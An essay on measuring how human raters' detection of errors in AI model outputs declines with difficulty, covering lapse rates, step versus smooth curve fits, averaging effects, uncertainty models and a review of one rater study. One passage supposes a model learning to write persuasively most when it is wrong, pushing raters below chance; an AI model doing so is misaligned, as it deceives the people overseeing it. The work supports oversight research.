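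Software written for stimuli that grow stronger usually fits the mirror image, which leaves the ceiling abruptly and approaches the floor slowly. Palamedes Toolbox's *The Weibull Family of Psychometric Functions* notes that the names are confusing too. The Gumbel function is also called the log-Weibull, and two related functions are named after Quick. A study that fits a Weibull should include the formula.

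*Sampling Plans for Fitting the Psychometric Function* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2005) reports simulations in which fitting the wrong form misestimated every parameter except the threshold. In simulations by Schütt and colleagues, however, the wrong form had little effect on the estimated threshold or width. Part of the difference may be that their program measures the width of every curve as the distance between its 5% and 95% points, whereas a raw slope parameter means something different in each formula. The choice of form matters most for the shoulders of the curve and for any prediction beyond the hardest level tested.

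### One careless miss

Suppose a curve predicts that a rater catches 99.9% of the errors at the easiest level, and she misses one because she was looking at her phone. That miss contributes ln 0.001, or −6.9, to the log-likelihood. If the curve allows a lapse rate of 2%, the miss has a probability of about 2.1% and contributes −3.9, which raises the log-likelihood by 3.0. Each easy error she catches then contributes about ln 0.98, or −0.02, instead of almost zero. Over 49 easy catches, this lowers the log-likelihood by about 1.0, which is less than the gain from the single miss.

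Without a lapse rate, the fit can make the miss more probable only by lowering the curve at the easy end. Lowering the predicted detection rate from 99.9% to 98% with the threshold fixed requires a 44% reduction in steepness, since the logit drops from 6.9 to 3.9. The data at other difficulty levels limit this change, but the miss still has a strong effect on the fit. The same problem occurs at the bottom of the curve if the analyst fixes the floor at zero and the rater happens to flag an output whose error was far too hard for her to detect.

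Wichmann and Hill give an example from a visual detection task with six blocks of 50 trials. With one trial left, the fitted slope was 1.045. They then supposed that the observer blinked on the last trial, at the easiest level, and guessed wrong. The slope dropped to 0.560 when the lapse rate was fixed at zero, but was 1.062 when the lapse rate was free to vary.

Wichmann and Hill simulated 672,000 experiments with lapse rates from 0 to 5%. Fixing the rate at zero made slopes up to 30% too shallow. Adding trials did not reduce this bias, and it narrowed the confidence intervals around the wrong value. Fixing the rate at a small number such as 2% worked only if the true rate was within about one percentage point of it. They therefore recommend estimating the lapse rate but constraining it to between 0 and 6%. In their simulations, this left thresholds and slopes essentially unbiased except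 in the smallest experiments.

Prins (2012), in *The psychometric function*, repeated the exercise and agreed that assuming no lapses causes serious bias, but found that freeing the lapse rate, as Wichmann and Hill advise, still left systematic errors in both threshold and slope. Prins, in *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate*, adds that the bias is worst when a program chooses each stimulus from the previous answers, because such programs place few trials where performance is nearly perfect. According to the website of the Palamedes Toolbox, a package for fitting these curves, data without trials near the ceiling contain almost no information about the lapse rate, but researchers very commonly free it anyway.

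Capping the lapse rate also causes problems. Schütt, Wichmann and colleagues refitted 489 real data sets with an older program that capped the rate at 5% and with their new one, which has no hard limit but uses a prior that makes high rates progressively less likely. Their results differed by more than 20% on 63 sets. In 45 of these, the observer had lapsed much more than 5% of the time, and the older program had compensated by fitting too wide a curve.

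When testing for a sudden drop, fixing the lapse rate at zero or capping it tightly biases the fit towards a gradual decline. The best protection is to include flawed outputs that any attentive rater would catch. If a rater catches all of 50 such errors, a lapse rate above about 6% is implausible.

### What counts as a lapse

Inattention is only one possible cause of a high fitted lapse rate. In *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, 17 rats judged whether a series of clicks or flashes was fast or slow. They lapsed on 21% of trials with clicks alone, 17% with flashes alone and 6% with both. Motor errors should be equally common in all three conditions, so they don't explain the differences. To test inattention, the experimenters added trials with both clicks and flashes in which the flashes carried no useful information, making the signal as conspicuous as before but less certain.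 A model in which uncertain rats sometimes try the less promising answer to learn how much reward it brings explained the results better than inattention did. Raters who never learn whether they were right have little reason to explore, so the result may not apply to them. Still, the rats' lapses varied with uncertainty, which is a reason not to assume the same lapse rate for easy algebra and hard topology.

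*Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* (Gupta, DePasquale and colleagues, 2024) describes another source of apparent lapses. In the study, 152 rats reported which side had played more clicks, and many favoured a side where they had just been rewarded. This bias shifts the curve one way after some trials and the other way after others. The average of the shifted curves approaches its ceiling and floor very slowly, so a sigmoid fitted to it shows lapses even though the rat used the evidence on every trial. On average, 17% of lapses depended on the previous trial. A rater may likewise become more suspicious after catching an error. An analyst can check for this by fitting separate curves to the outputs that followed a flag and those that followed a pass.

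A rater can also look careless because the task is too hard for her. Deroche, Lu and colleagues (2014), in *Deficits in the pitch sensitivity of cochlear-implanted children speaking English or Mandarin*, asked children which of three sounds differed in pitch. Some could barely do this even with the largest difference, so the experimenters allowed the fitted lapse rate to go up to about 60% and attributed high values to the difficulty of the task. When the rate reached 50 to 60%, the children were usually doing no better than guessing, and the experimenters did not fit a curve.

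Suppose a rater catches 60% of errors at the two easiest levels and then drops to 10%. If the lapse rate is free to vary, the fitted curve describes a careless rater whose detection drops suddenly. If the lapse rate is capped at 6%, the curve describes a careful rater whose detection declines gradually and who was already struggling at the easiest level tested. The counts at those levels can't show which description is right, but her results on blatant errors can. If she catches 98% of those, her ceiling is not 60%, and the first description is wrong.

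### How many outputs, and how hard

At a difficulty level where raters catch about half the errors, 100 judgements of 100 different outputs give a standard error of √(0.25/100), or 5 percentage points. If ten raters instead judge the same ten outputs, and the catch rate varies between outputs with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 7.8 points. Ten times as many raters would reduce it only to about 6.5 points.

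Outputs at the best difficulty for measuring the threshold are the least useful for measuring steepness. The table shows standard errors for 100 flawed outputs, assuming a logistic curve with a known floor of 0% and a known ceiling of 100%.

| Where the 100 outputs lie on the curve | Threshold, as a share of the spread | Steepness, as a share of its value |
|---|---|---|
| All at 50% | 9% | no estimate |
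| Half at 62%, half at 38% | 9% | 41% |
| Five equal groups from 88% to 12% | 11% | 20% |
| Half at 92%, half at 8% | 16% | 15% |

Estimating steepness requires data from both shoulders of the curve. Even with the best placement, it takes about 230 outputs to get a standard error of a tenth of the steepness, whereas 83 outputs at the midpoint locate the threshold to within a tenth of the spread. More outputs are needed if the curve's floor and ceiling are unknown. Wichmann and Hill found 120 trials too few for reliable estimates under some placements, and Jones, Kalwarowsky and colleagues say that an accurate psychometric function typically takes hundreds (*Optimizing the rapid measurement of detection thresholds in infants*, 2015). At eight minutes per output, 300 flawed and 300 sound outputs would take 80 hours.

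Placing every output at 92% and 8% would also make it impossible to determine the curve's shape between those points, because any sigmoid can pass through two points. Schütt and colleagues recommend many trials at few levels, mixed in random order. That is good advice for estimating a curve whose shape is already known, but testing for a sudden drop requires levels close together wherever the drop might be. The simplest way to find that region is to run a first round with widely spaced levels.

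A program can also choose each output during the session. Prins proposes a method that picks the next stimulus to reduce uncertainty about threshold and slope together, and that presents very easy stimuli only when knowing the lapse rate would help estimate those two. This method requires a pool of outputs whose difficulty is already known.

### Smooth curve or step

A step model is the simplest model of collapse. Its three parameters are the constant share of errors the rater catches up to a break, the lower constant share caught after it, and the position of the break. For the rater who caught 18, 14, 10, 6 and 2 errors out of 20, two steps fit equally well, a drop from 70% to 20% just after difficulty 5 and a drop from 80% to 30% just before it. Each has a log-likelihood of −56.7, which is 5.2 lower than the logistic curve's.

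Information criteria adjust such comparisons for the number of parameters. Akaike's criterion (AIC) is twice the number of parameters minus twice the log-likelihood, and lower is better. The AIC of a four-parameter logistic curve, with floor and ceiling free, is 8.4 lower than the step's. The Bayesian criterion (BIC) multiplies the number of parameters by ln N instead of 2, where N is the number of judgements, and the logistic's BIC is 5.8 lower than the step's. With half as many judgements (50) in the same proportions, the differences fall to 3.2 and 1.3, which would leave some doubt about the shape of even a decline this gradual.

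Held-out prediction is a more direct test of whether a model has the right shape. The analyst leaves out a whole level, fits both models to the rest and compares their predictions for the missing level. With difficulty 5 left out, the logistic curve predicts 50% there, and the step predicts 80% or 20%, depending on which side of difficulty 5 the break falls. She caught 10 of 20, so the step's log-likelihood for that level is 4.5 units lower than the curve's. Leaving out random judgements instead of whole levels is a weaker test, because both models are still fitted to results from every difficulty.

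Now take a rater who flags one sound output in 20 and whose detection seems to collapse:

| Difficulty | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 20 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 1 | 1 |

A step with its break anywhere between 5 and 7 fits these counts perfectly, and so does a logistic curve if it is steep enough. A logistic curve with a threshold of 6 and a spread of one point fits only 1.9 units worse than the step, which is roughly the conventional limit for a 95% interval. The data are therefore compatible with any spread from zero to about one point.

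This limitation is general because a four-parameter logistic curve approaches a step as its steepness grows, so it can always match the step's likelihood. AIC can favour the step by at most 2, the penalty for one extra parameter, but it can favour the smooth curve by any amount. BIC can favour the step by up to ln N, which is 4.6 for the 100 judgements here. That difference comes entirely from the penalty and would be the same if the true spread were a tenth of a point, so it is not evidence that the drop is vertical rather than just steep.

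A default Bayesian prior can instead bias the fit against a sudden drop. The prior in Schütt and colleagues' program rules out any curve that falls from 95% to 5% over less than the gap between neighbouring levels, and gives full weight only to falls at least twice that long. On this scale, it makes spreads below 0.75 points impossible and spreads below 1.5 unlikely, whatever the rater does. Schütt and colleagues had good reason to add the limit, because the older program often fitted a step to experiments with only two to four blocks. Anyone testing for a sudden drop would have to replace this prior.

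Testing new outputs inside the gap can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose the rater checks 20 flawed outputs at difficulty 6 and catches 10. A logistic curve can pass close to all six points. With a step, the new level must fall on one side of the break, so the fit is 9.7 units worse even after adjusting the ceiling. If she catches 19 or 1 instead, the ambiguity remains, but the gap is half as wide. Similarly, testing about 60 flawed outputs halfway between the second and third levels would distinguish the two curves that both fitted the first rater's hit rates of 95%, 70% and 20%.

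A result of 10 out of 20 could still mean two things. Each output may be a toss-up for her, or she may reliably catch half of them and reliably miss the rest. The second could happen if the outputs labelled 6 really range from 5 to 7 and her detection drops sharply in the middle of that range. To help distinguish the two, several equally competent raters can check the same 20 outputs. If nearly all of them catch the same ten, the sharp drop may be real.

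The step is also a crude model of what happens when a task exceeds someone's competence. A more realistic model keeps detection constant up to a breakpoint, after which its logit falls linearly. The ordinary significance test doesn't work for this model, because the breakpoint has no meaning if there is no break. The analyst can instead simulate many data sets from the fitted smooth curve, fit both models to each, and count how often the breakpoint model's advantage is at least as large as it was in the real data.

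Reporting an interval for the spread is usually more informative than declaring the drop gradual or sudden. Steepness is a poor measure for this purpose because it has no upper limit. Rinderknecht, Lambercy and Gassert (2018) point out in *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* that errors in very steep slopes grow towards infinity although the curves look almost identical. They rescale slopes to run from 0 for a flat line to 1 for a step. The spread also avoids this problem because it shrinks to zero as the curve approaches a step. Researchers could decide beforehand that a spread below one doubling of solving time counts as a collapse, then check whether the interval lies below, above or across that threshold.

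### Fitting many raters together

Few raters will ever check enough outputs for a curve of their own. A mixed-effects model estimates all the raters at once. It gives rater j her own threshold αⱼ and steepness βⱼ, and assumes that these values scatter around a group average:

logit P = βⱼ(αⱼ − xᵢ) + uᵢ

Here xᵢ is the difficulty of output i on the outside scale, and uᵢ allows that output to be easier or harder than its label suggests. Without uᵢ, the model would treat ten raters' answers about one output as ten separate pieces of evidence about its difficulty level. The model needs a steepness for each rater as well as a baseline, because otherwise the fit can't show whether some raters' error detection drops suddenly while others' declines gradually. Tan and colleagues' model has only the personal baseline.

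The model pulls each rater's estimates towards the group average, and pulls harder when the rater's own data are weak. If thresholds vary between raters with a standard deviation of 1 point, and one rater's threshold has a standard error of 0.48, as in the first example, her own data get 81% of the weight. If those data suggest a threshold of 7 and the group averages 5, the model's estimate is 6.6. Steepness estimates move further, because if steepness typically varies by 20% between raters and the standard error is also 20%, the rater's data and the group average get equal weight. A rater who seems twice as steep as the group is then estimated to be only 1.4 times as steep.

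Fitting all raters together in a hierarchical model protects against mistaking a chance run of results for a sudden drop, but it can also hide a real one. These models usually assume that log-steepness is normally distributed across raters. If most raters decline gradually and a few drop suddenly, such a model will estimate a moderately steep curve for the group and pull the estimates for those few towards it. An analyst who suspects this can fit a model with two groups of raters and compare its held-out predictions with those of the simpler model, but this requires many raters who have judged outputs near their own thresholds.

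Prins suggests estimating one lapse rate from all of an observer's data, because lapses are too rare to measure separately in each condition. A rater who checks algebra, code and medical summaries could then have three thresholds and three values of steepness but a single lapse rate. A likelihood-ratio test or AIC can show whether the three curves need different steepness. If her lapses depend on how uncertain she is, as the rats' did, a shared rate would be wrong, and her performance on blatant errors in each subject would show this.

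## Why a curve comes out steep or shallow

Two groups of raters can produce the same detection curve for different reasons. The analysis itself affects steepness, since rescaling the difficulty axis changes any slope and fixing the lapse rate too low flattens the curve. Steepness can also depend on the raters, the outputs or how people weigh evidence. A study can test each of these explanations, and some of them can make a group's detection rate appear to fall gradually even when each rater's drops sharply.

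### Averaging over raters

Suppose each rater's curve is a cumulative normal with standard deviation σ, so that rater j catches an error of difficulty x with probability Φ((αⱼ − x)/σ). Her spread is then 1.35σ. This is the same as saying that she catches the error whenever her threshold αⱼ, plus a random amount with standard deviation σ, exceeds x. If thresholds also vary between raters, with mean μ and standard deviation τ, then for a rater picked at random there are two independent sources of variation. Their variances add, so the average curve is

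P(x) = Φ((μ − x) / √(σ² + τ²))

With σ = 0.5 and τ = 2, the average has a standard deviation of √4.25, or 2.06, and is four times shallower than any rater's own curve. If the mean threshold is 5, the results look like this:

| Difficulty | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater with a threshold of 5 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 50% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all raters | 97% | 83% | 69% | 50% | 31% | 17% | 3% |

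Swapping the two numbers, so that σ = 2 and τ = 0.5, gives exactly the same average, but now everyone declines gradually and at about the same difficulty. No amount of data on the average can distinguish the two groups, but two judgements per rater can. If each rater judges two different errors of difficulty 5, where the group catches half, a rater in the group whose members collapse catches both or misses both 89% of the time, because most raters are either well within their competence or well beyond it. In the group whose members decline gradually, this happens 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

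Pooling results from several raters with steep curves can produce a shallow curve. Suppose five raters have thresholds of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, each with σ = 0.5, and each checks four flawed outputs at every odd level from 1 to 9. At level 1, four of them catch everything and the fifth catches about half, which makes 18 out of 20. The expected totals at the five levels are 18, 14, 10, 6 and 2. These match the counts of the single rater whose results fitted a smooth curve much better than a step, so the same comparison would favour the smooth curve here too. The fitted spread of 4.3 points would be correct for the group but far too large for any one rater, since each has a spread of about 0.7.

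Psychologists have long warned about averaging across individuals, mostly in connection with learning curves. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, a paper on how people learn categories, recalls William Estes's warning that a mean curve can arise from an infinite variety of individual curves. A person may improve all at once on discovering the rule, but people discover it at different times, so the group average rises gradually. *Slow or sudden*, a 2022 review of research on animal learning, traces the complaint back to the 1930s. It lists group averaging among the reasons researchers came to think of learning as slow, although many individual animals go from novice to expert quickly. According to *Revisiting Hebb* (2026), almost every experiment on memory for repeated lists shows gradual improvement in the pooled data, which does not guarantee that anyone learns gradually.

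Repeating the study doesn't correct a misleading average curve, because an averaged pattern can replicate reliably without describing any individual. Adding raters only makes the estimate of that curve more precise. The Psychonomic Society's *Betrayed by averaging* describes research on people's choices in which the participants fell into several clusters, none of which looked like the average.

One remedy is to average difficulties instead of error rates. The Psychonomic Society's *On being SMARTer than Vincent* illustrates this with five people whose error rates rise equally steeply with difficulty, but from different starting points. Averaging their error rates at each difficulty gives a much shallower curve than any one person's. Averaging the difficulties at which they reach each error rate (10%, 30%, 50% and so on) gives exactly the curve of the person in the middle. Psychologists call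 this method vincentizing, after the biologist S. B. Vincent, who did something similar in 1912. It requires a usable curve for every rater, which few studies of model outputs will have, and works only in fairly simple cases. Hierarchical models, which fit all the raters together, are the modern alternative.

It is safer to infer steep individual curves from a steep average than shallow ones from a shallow average. Averaging can never produce a curve steeper than the steepest individual one, so if a group's average falls steeply, at least some of its members' curves must too. This holds only if the same raters, or random samples of them, worked at every difficulty level. If weaker raters got the harder outputs, the average could fall faster than any individual's curve.

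Differences in caution also spread out the raters' thresholds. In the earlier case, sensitivity falls by half a standard deviation per level, so each rater's σ is 2 levels. If the raters differ only in caution and their cut-offs have a standard deviation of 1, their thresholds have a standard deviation of 2 levels, and the averaged curve is 1.4 times shallower than each rater's own. Confidence ratings remove this part of the flattening because they let the analyst compare raters at the same false-alarm rate.

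### Averaging over outputs

Variation between outputs flattens the curve in the same way. If outputs with the same difficulty label differ in how hard their errors are to see, with a standard deviation of ω, the curve averaged over raters and outputs has a standard deviation of √(σ² + τ² + ω²). Unlike variation between raters, this variation also flattens a single rater's curve. With σ = 0.5 and ω = 1, that rater's measured curve has a standard deviation of 1.12 and is less than half as steep as it would be for errors of one fixed difficulty. Fitting each rater separately would therefore not be enough to reveal a collapse.

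For people who check model outputs, ω may well be large, because a label such as expert solving time describes the problem, while the rater has to notice a particular mistake in a particular solution. A solution to a four-hour problem can contain a wrong sign that any student would spot, and there can be a subtle gap in a solution to a ten-minute problem.

In a vision experiment, the researcher can measure σ directly by showing the same flash hundreds of times. That doesn't work with a flawed proof, because a rater who has caught the error once will remember it. Researchers have to compare results across raters and outputs instead. Suppose σ = 0.5, the variation between raters is τ = 2 and the variation between outputs is ω = 1. At the difficulty where the group catches half of the errors, one rater has the same result on two outputs 78% of the time, and two raters have the same result on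 one output 56% of the time. One rater's results agree more than 50% of the time when raters differ in skill, and two raters agree more than 50% of the time when some outputs are harder than others. If both figures are close to 50%, the shallow curve reflects uncertainty in each judgement.

### Not knowing where the error is

In 1961 Wilson Tanner noticed that people trying to detect a faint signal behave as if they were unsure exactly what they are looking for. Denis Pelli's 1985 paper, *Uncertainty explains many aspects of visual contrast detection and discrimination*, turned this into a model in which the observer is uncertain among many possible signals and chooses the most likely one. The observer monitors sources of information called channels. Most channels are irrelevant to the signal, but their noise can cause a false alarm.

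Eskew, Stromeyer and colleagues (1991), in *Detection uncertainty and the facilitation of chromatic detection by luminance contours*, give the equations for the case of one relevant channel among M. The observer responds when any channel exceeds the cut-off k. A signal raises the average of the relevant channel by s standard deviations and leaves the others alone. (Here s is a strength, not the rate of decline it stood for earlier.) An observer stays silent only if every channel stays below the cut-off, so

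F = 1 − Φ(k)^M

H = 1 − Φ(k − s) × Φ(k)^(M−1)

Suppose, then, that a rater looks for one faulty step in an answer of M steps, and treats every step as a channel. The step's strength s is how much more suspicious it looks than a sound step, on average. With a fixed k, her false alarms would multiply as the answers got longer. If she flags 10% of sound one-step answers, she would flag 65% of sound ten-step answers and practically all hundred-step ones. A sensible rater would raise her cut-off. If she raises it just enough to keep her false-alarm rate at 10%, her hit rates are:

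| Strength of the faulty step (s) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 39% | 76% | 96% | 99.7% | 100% |
| 10 steps | 18% | 44% | 78% | 96% | 99.7% |
| 100 steps | 12% | 23% | 52% | 84% | 98% |

Errors must be stronger to stand out in a long answer, and detection also falls more steeply as they weaken. For a single step, the sigmoid falls from 75% to 25% as the strength shrinks by 1.3 halvings. With 100 steps, the same fall takes only 0.64 halvings, so the curve is about twice as steep. This steepening appears only when the axis counts halvings of strength. Plotted against s itself, the three curves have nearly the same spread and differ mainly in position.

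The irrelevant channels matter little when the signal is strong, so the last column of the table hardly changes with length. The vision researcher Solomon similarly argues that uncertainty should affect only very faint visual stimuli.

Length has a different effect when it increases with difficulty. If s stays at 3 while answers grow from 1 step to 10, 100 and 1,000, the hit rate falls very gradually, from 96% to 78%, 52% and 32%, or about 20 points for every tenfold increase in length. So uncertainty makes detection more sensitive to the strength of an error in answers of a given length, but longer answers alone would not make the hit rate collapse.

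Applying Pelli's model to written answers is an inference. The model's channels are independent and all operate at once, but a rater reads the steps in order, judges each one in light of the last, and may stop at the first suspicious line or lose patience before the end.

An experimenter can test this inference by telling the rater which step to check. In the table, this would raise the hit rate for an error of strength 3 in a hundred-step answer from 52% to 96%. It would also make the curve shallower, since only one channel remains. The experimenter would have to mark a step in sound answers too, or the mark would reveal the error. If marking the step makes no difference, the rater has trouble judging the step rather than finding it.

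Even if a cue improves detection and makes the curve shallower, that doesn't prove uncertainty was the cause. Eskew and colleagues studied faint red or green flashes, which look like vague blobs with no clear beginning or end. A simultaneous change in brightness gives the flash a sharp outline. When observers chose between two intervals, the outline halved the threshold and made the curve shallower. This matched the uncertainty model if the outline cut the number of channels to one or two, from nine for one observer and four for the other.

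They then repeated the test with yes-or-no answers, where the model makes a different prediction. Correcting the hit rate for guessing gives

(H − F) / (1 − F) = 1 − Φ(k − s) / Φ(k)

As long as the cut-off stays the same, the corrected curve should not depend on M, the number of channels the observer monitors, so the outline should not have helped. But it halved the threshold for both observers. Measurements of ROC curves did not support the uncertainty explanation either. In *Theory and data for area summation of contrast with and without uncertainty* (Meese and Summers, 2012), mixing stimuli of different sizes, which makes observers less sure what to look for, did not change the slope.

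For raters, this means that a flag-or-pass study and a study of pairs may disagree about whether long answers make the curve steeper, so each needs false-alarm rates for every length. It also means that a difference in steepness is hard to establish. Eskew and colleagues based each curve on at least 1,000 trials with a signal, and the 90% interval for the steepness parameter of one curve still ran from 0.9 to 2.3.

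### How fast the evidence grows

Even with a single step to judge, sensitivity need not be proportional to the strength of the evidence. A common assumption is that it grows as a power:

d′ = (s/s₀)^b

s₀ is the strength at which d′ equals 1. If b is 1, doubling the strength doubles d′, and the detection curve is a cumulative normal in s, as Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005) explain. If b is 2, doubling the strength quadruples d′. Accuracy in a paired design is Φ(d′/√2), which gives:

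| Strength (s/s₀) | 4 | 2 | 1 | ½ | ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.5 | 92% | 84% | 76% | 69% | 64% |
| b = 1 | 99.8% | 92% | 76% | 64% | 57% |
| b = 2 | 100% | 99.8% | 76% | 57% | 52% |

All three raters perform equally well at s₀. When the strength falls by a factor of four, the rater with b = 2 goes from near-perfect to near chance, while the performance of the rater with b = 0.5 barely changes.

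Researchers usually fit such data with a Weibull function, which for pairs is

P = 1 − ½ exp(−(s/a)^w)

where a is the threshold strength and w sets the steepness. May and Solomon (2013), in *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function*, prove that w is close to 1.30 × b when the noise is normal. Their argument compares the slopes of the two curves where s = a, with the logarithm of s on the horizontal axis. The Weibull function equals 1 − ½e⁻¹ there, or 82%, and its slope is w/2e. The power-law curve reaches 82% where d′/√2 is 0.90. Because d′ grows as the power b, its slope there is b × 0.90 × 0.266, where 0.266 is the height of the standard bell curve at 0.90. Setting the slopes equal gives w = 1.30b. Pelli had earlier found 1.25b with a different way of fitting.

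In vision, w is around 3 (b = 2.3) when people detect a pattern against a blank background and about 1.4 (b = 1.1) when they compare two clearly visible patterns. Foley and Legge (1981), in *Contrast detection and near-threshold discrimination in human vision*, found the same difference and explained both results by a response that accelerates as contrast rises. By analogy, a rater who searches a sound-looking answer for an error might have a steeper curve than one who picks the better of two answers with obvious errors, but this would need testing on text before anyone relied on it.

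The shape of the noise also affects the curve's steepness, though less. May and Solomon calculate that the multiplier falls from 1.30 for normal noise to 1 for Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. If occasional large errors, such as from misreading the notation, gave a rater Laplace noise, her curve would be about a quarter less steep than with normal noise.

Uncertainty and an accelerating response produce almost the same curve. In the hundred-step example, the evidence from each step grows in proportion to its strength, yet doubling the strength of the faulty step from 2 to 4 multiplies d′ for the whole answer by 4.3, as if b were about 2.1. With ten steps, the apparent exponent is 1.4. Pelli's model was meant to explain why d′ looks like a power of contrast. Marking the step to be checked would help separate the two explanations, because the exponent should then fall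 towards 1 if it comes from uncertainty, but not if it comes from the rater's response to the step.

To estimate b, an experimenter needs a measure of strength that doesn't come from the curve, such as the size of a planted error. If a rater's d′ is 2 for final figures wrong by 20% and 0.5 for those wrong by 10%, halving the error has divided d′ by four, so b is 2. With more than two sizes, a plot of log d′ against log size should be a straight line with slope b. The exponent b has no clear meaning for errors that have no size.

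### Changing strategy

All the mechanisms so far depend on the rater doing the same task as the material gets harder. But when she can no longer follow the argument, she still has to give a verdict, and she may base it on features she can judge, such as the answer's fluency, length or confident tone.

Suppose she works through a share q of the outputs at some level and judges the rest by their surface. Her hit rate is then a mixture of two curves:

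H = q × H_work + (1 − q) × H_surface

The same formula holds for false alarms. Suppose she flags 90% of flawed answers and 10% of sound ones when she works through them. When she judges by surface, she flags whatever looks clumsy, so the effect depends on which answers look clumsy. The table gives values of d′, assuming that when she judges by surface she flags 40% of flawed and 20% of sound answers if the surface features are helpful, 30% of both if they are uninformative, and 20% of flawed and 40% of sound answers if they are misleading.

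| Share worked through (q) | Helpful features | Uninformative features | Misleading features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 75% | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 25% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0% | 0.6 | 0.0 | −0.6 |

If flawed answers are the more polished ones, d′ reaches zero when she works through a fifth of the outputs and is negative when she works through fewer. She is then more likely to flag a sound answer than a flawed one, which is worse than chance. Some experiments create this situation deliberately, with outputs written to mislead. It could also arise unintentionally, if a model has learned to write in a way that raters approve of and does so most successfully when it is wrong.

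The standard detection curve can't represent this, because its floor is the false-alarm rate, where d′ is zero. The fitted curve will level off at that floor even if the data fall below it. Estimating d′ separately at each level avoids the problem, but putting a d′ of −0.6 two standard errors below zero requires about 42 flawed and 42 sound outputs at that level. Errors in the answer key that are unrelated to what the rater sees are unlikely to explain a clearly negative value. When flawed and sound outputs are equally common, such errors reverse the sign only if more than half of the labels are wrong.

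The steepness of the mixed curve depends on how q changes with difficulty. If she gives up on a few more outputs at each level, detection declines gradually. If she gives up on everything beyond some level, detection drops abruptly there, even if her ability to judge the material declines slowly. In the earlier example, working through the solutions would give her a d′ of 2 at level 4, 1.5 at level 5 and 1 at level 6. If she stops working through them at level 5 and the surface features are uninformative, d′ falls from 2 to 0 between levels 4 and 5. Much of that drop comes from reduced effort, not lack of ability, because she could still reach a d′ of 1.5 at level 5 by working through the solutions.

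Research on perception shows that people shift between ways of deciding, though in much simpler tasks. Weilnhammer, Stuke and colleagues (2023), in *Sensory processing in humans and mice fluctuates between external and internal modes*, analysed 66 studies in which 4,317 people made two-way choices about what they perceived. People went through stretches in which the stimulus influenced their answers less and they leaned more towards repeating their previous answer, rather than just answering more randomly. They repeated it on 56% of the trials they got wrong and 52% of those they got right, so the effect is small.

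Participants were most confident when either the stimulus or their own previous answers strongly influenced them. If raters are similar, asking them how sure they are will not show when they have stopped working through the material, because they may feel sure for the wrong reason. A better test is to give each rater either a plain or a polished version of the same answer, with the same steps and the same error. If polish changes how often raters flag hard answers but not easy ones, they have switched to judging the hard answers by how polished they look. A drop in reading time on hard answers would also suggest this.

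### Telling the mechanisms apart

Several of these mechanisms can operate in the same study, and some work against each other. For example, if each rater gives up suddenly but at a different difficulty level, the average curve will be smooth. It makes sense to look for variation between raters and between outputs first, because the other checks concern the shape of an individual's curve.

| Mechanism | Effect on the curve | What would reveal it |
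|---|---|---|
| Raters have different thresholds | Average shallower than each rater's curve | A rater tends to catch both or miss both of two equally hard errors |
| Outputs with the same label differ in difficulty | Shallower, even for one rater | Different raters catch and miss the same errors |
| The rater doesn't know where the error is | Steeper, when the axis shows the logarithm of strength | Marking the step raises detection and makes the curve shallower |
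| Harder problems have longer answers | An additional gradual decline | The decline shrinks when all answers have the same length |
| Evidence grows as a power of strength | Steeper if b is above 1, shallower if b is below 1 | The slope of log d′ against log error size stays the same when the step is marked |
| The rater switches to surface features | Steeper if she switches suddenly, shallower if she switches on a growing share of outputs | Polishing an answer changes her verdict on hard material only, her reading time drops, or d′ falls below zero |

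## What studies of people checking model outputs have found

None of the studies in this section was designed to measure a detection curve, though several contain parts of one. How much each study adds on whether detection declines gradually or collapses depends on whether it reports how often people flag sound outputs, whether it has enough levels on an external scale to estimate the curve's steepness, and whether it averages over raters. The experiments described earlier leave this question mostly open. Goulas and colleagues' teachers saw only wrong marks, Tan and colleagues' participants watched for a drop in an aid's reliability rather than for individual errors, and the judges in Engels and colleagues' debates were language models.

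### Non-experts in five domains

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) covered the widest range of material in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested 32 models that OpenAI, Meta and the BigScience project released between 2020 and 2023, so the results come from models several generations old. The tasks were sums of up to 100 digits, anagrams of 3 to 20 letters, geography questions about the largest city near another city, science questions from elementary to graduate level, and practical jobs such as reformatting a schedule. In an online survey, mostly non-expert participants marked model outputs as correct, incorrect or avoidant (the model had dodged the question), or said they were unsure.

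The difficulty scale runs from 0 to 100 and comes from a separate survey, in which people estimated what percentage of average people would fail a question. For most domains, Zhou and colleagues counted a feature of the question, such as the carries in a sum or the letters in an anagram, and converted the count to expected failure with a logistic curve. The sum 24427 + 7120 scores 35, and a seven-letter anagram scores 50.

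The researchers worried most about people accepting a wrong answer as right. This error was rare enough to leave a safe range of difficulty only for easy sums and for a wider range of anagrams, which they attribute to how easy these answers are to verify. The difficulty scale measures how hard a problem is to solve, so it overstates how hard the anagrams are to check.

The other three domains had almost no safe range, but in geography this may be because there were few easy questions. The three examples in the paper have difficulty scores of 92, 93 and almost 100. If most of the questions are that hard, the results cover only questions beyond an average person's competence and can't show how detection changes as questions approach that limit.

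The share of all outputs that are wrong but accepted depends on how often the model is wrong as well as how often people miss its errors. Suppose people miss 30% of errors at every difficulty level, while the model is wrong on 10% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones. The share then rises from 3% to 18%, although people are just as good at catching errors at both levels.

Zhou and colleagues also report that people did not reject more outputs as the questions got harder, although the models made more errors. This sets a limit on detection. If a share e of the outputs at some level is wrong, the share that people reject is

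R = eH + (1 − e)F

so the hit rate H can't exceed R/e. If people reject 30% of the outputs at a level where 80% are wrong, they catch at most 37.5% of the errors.

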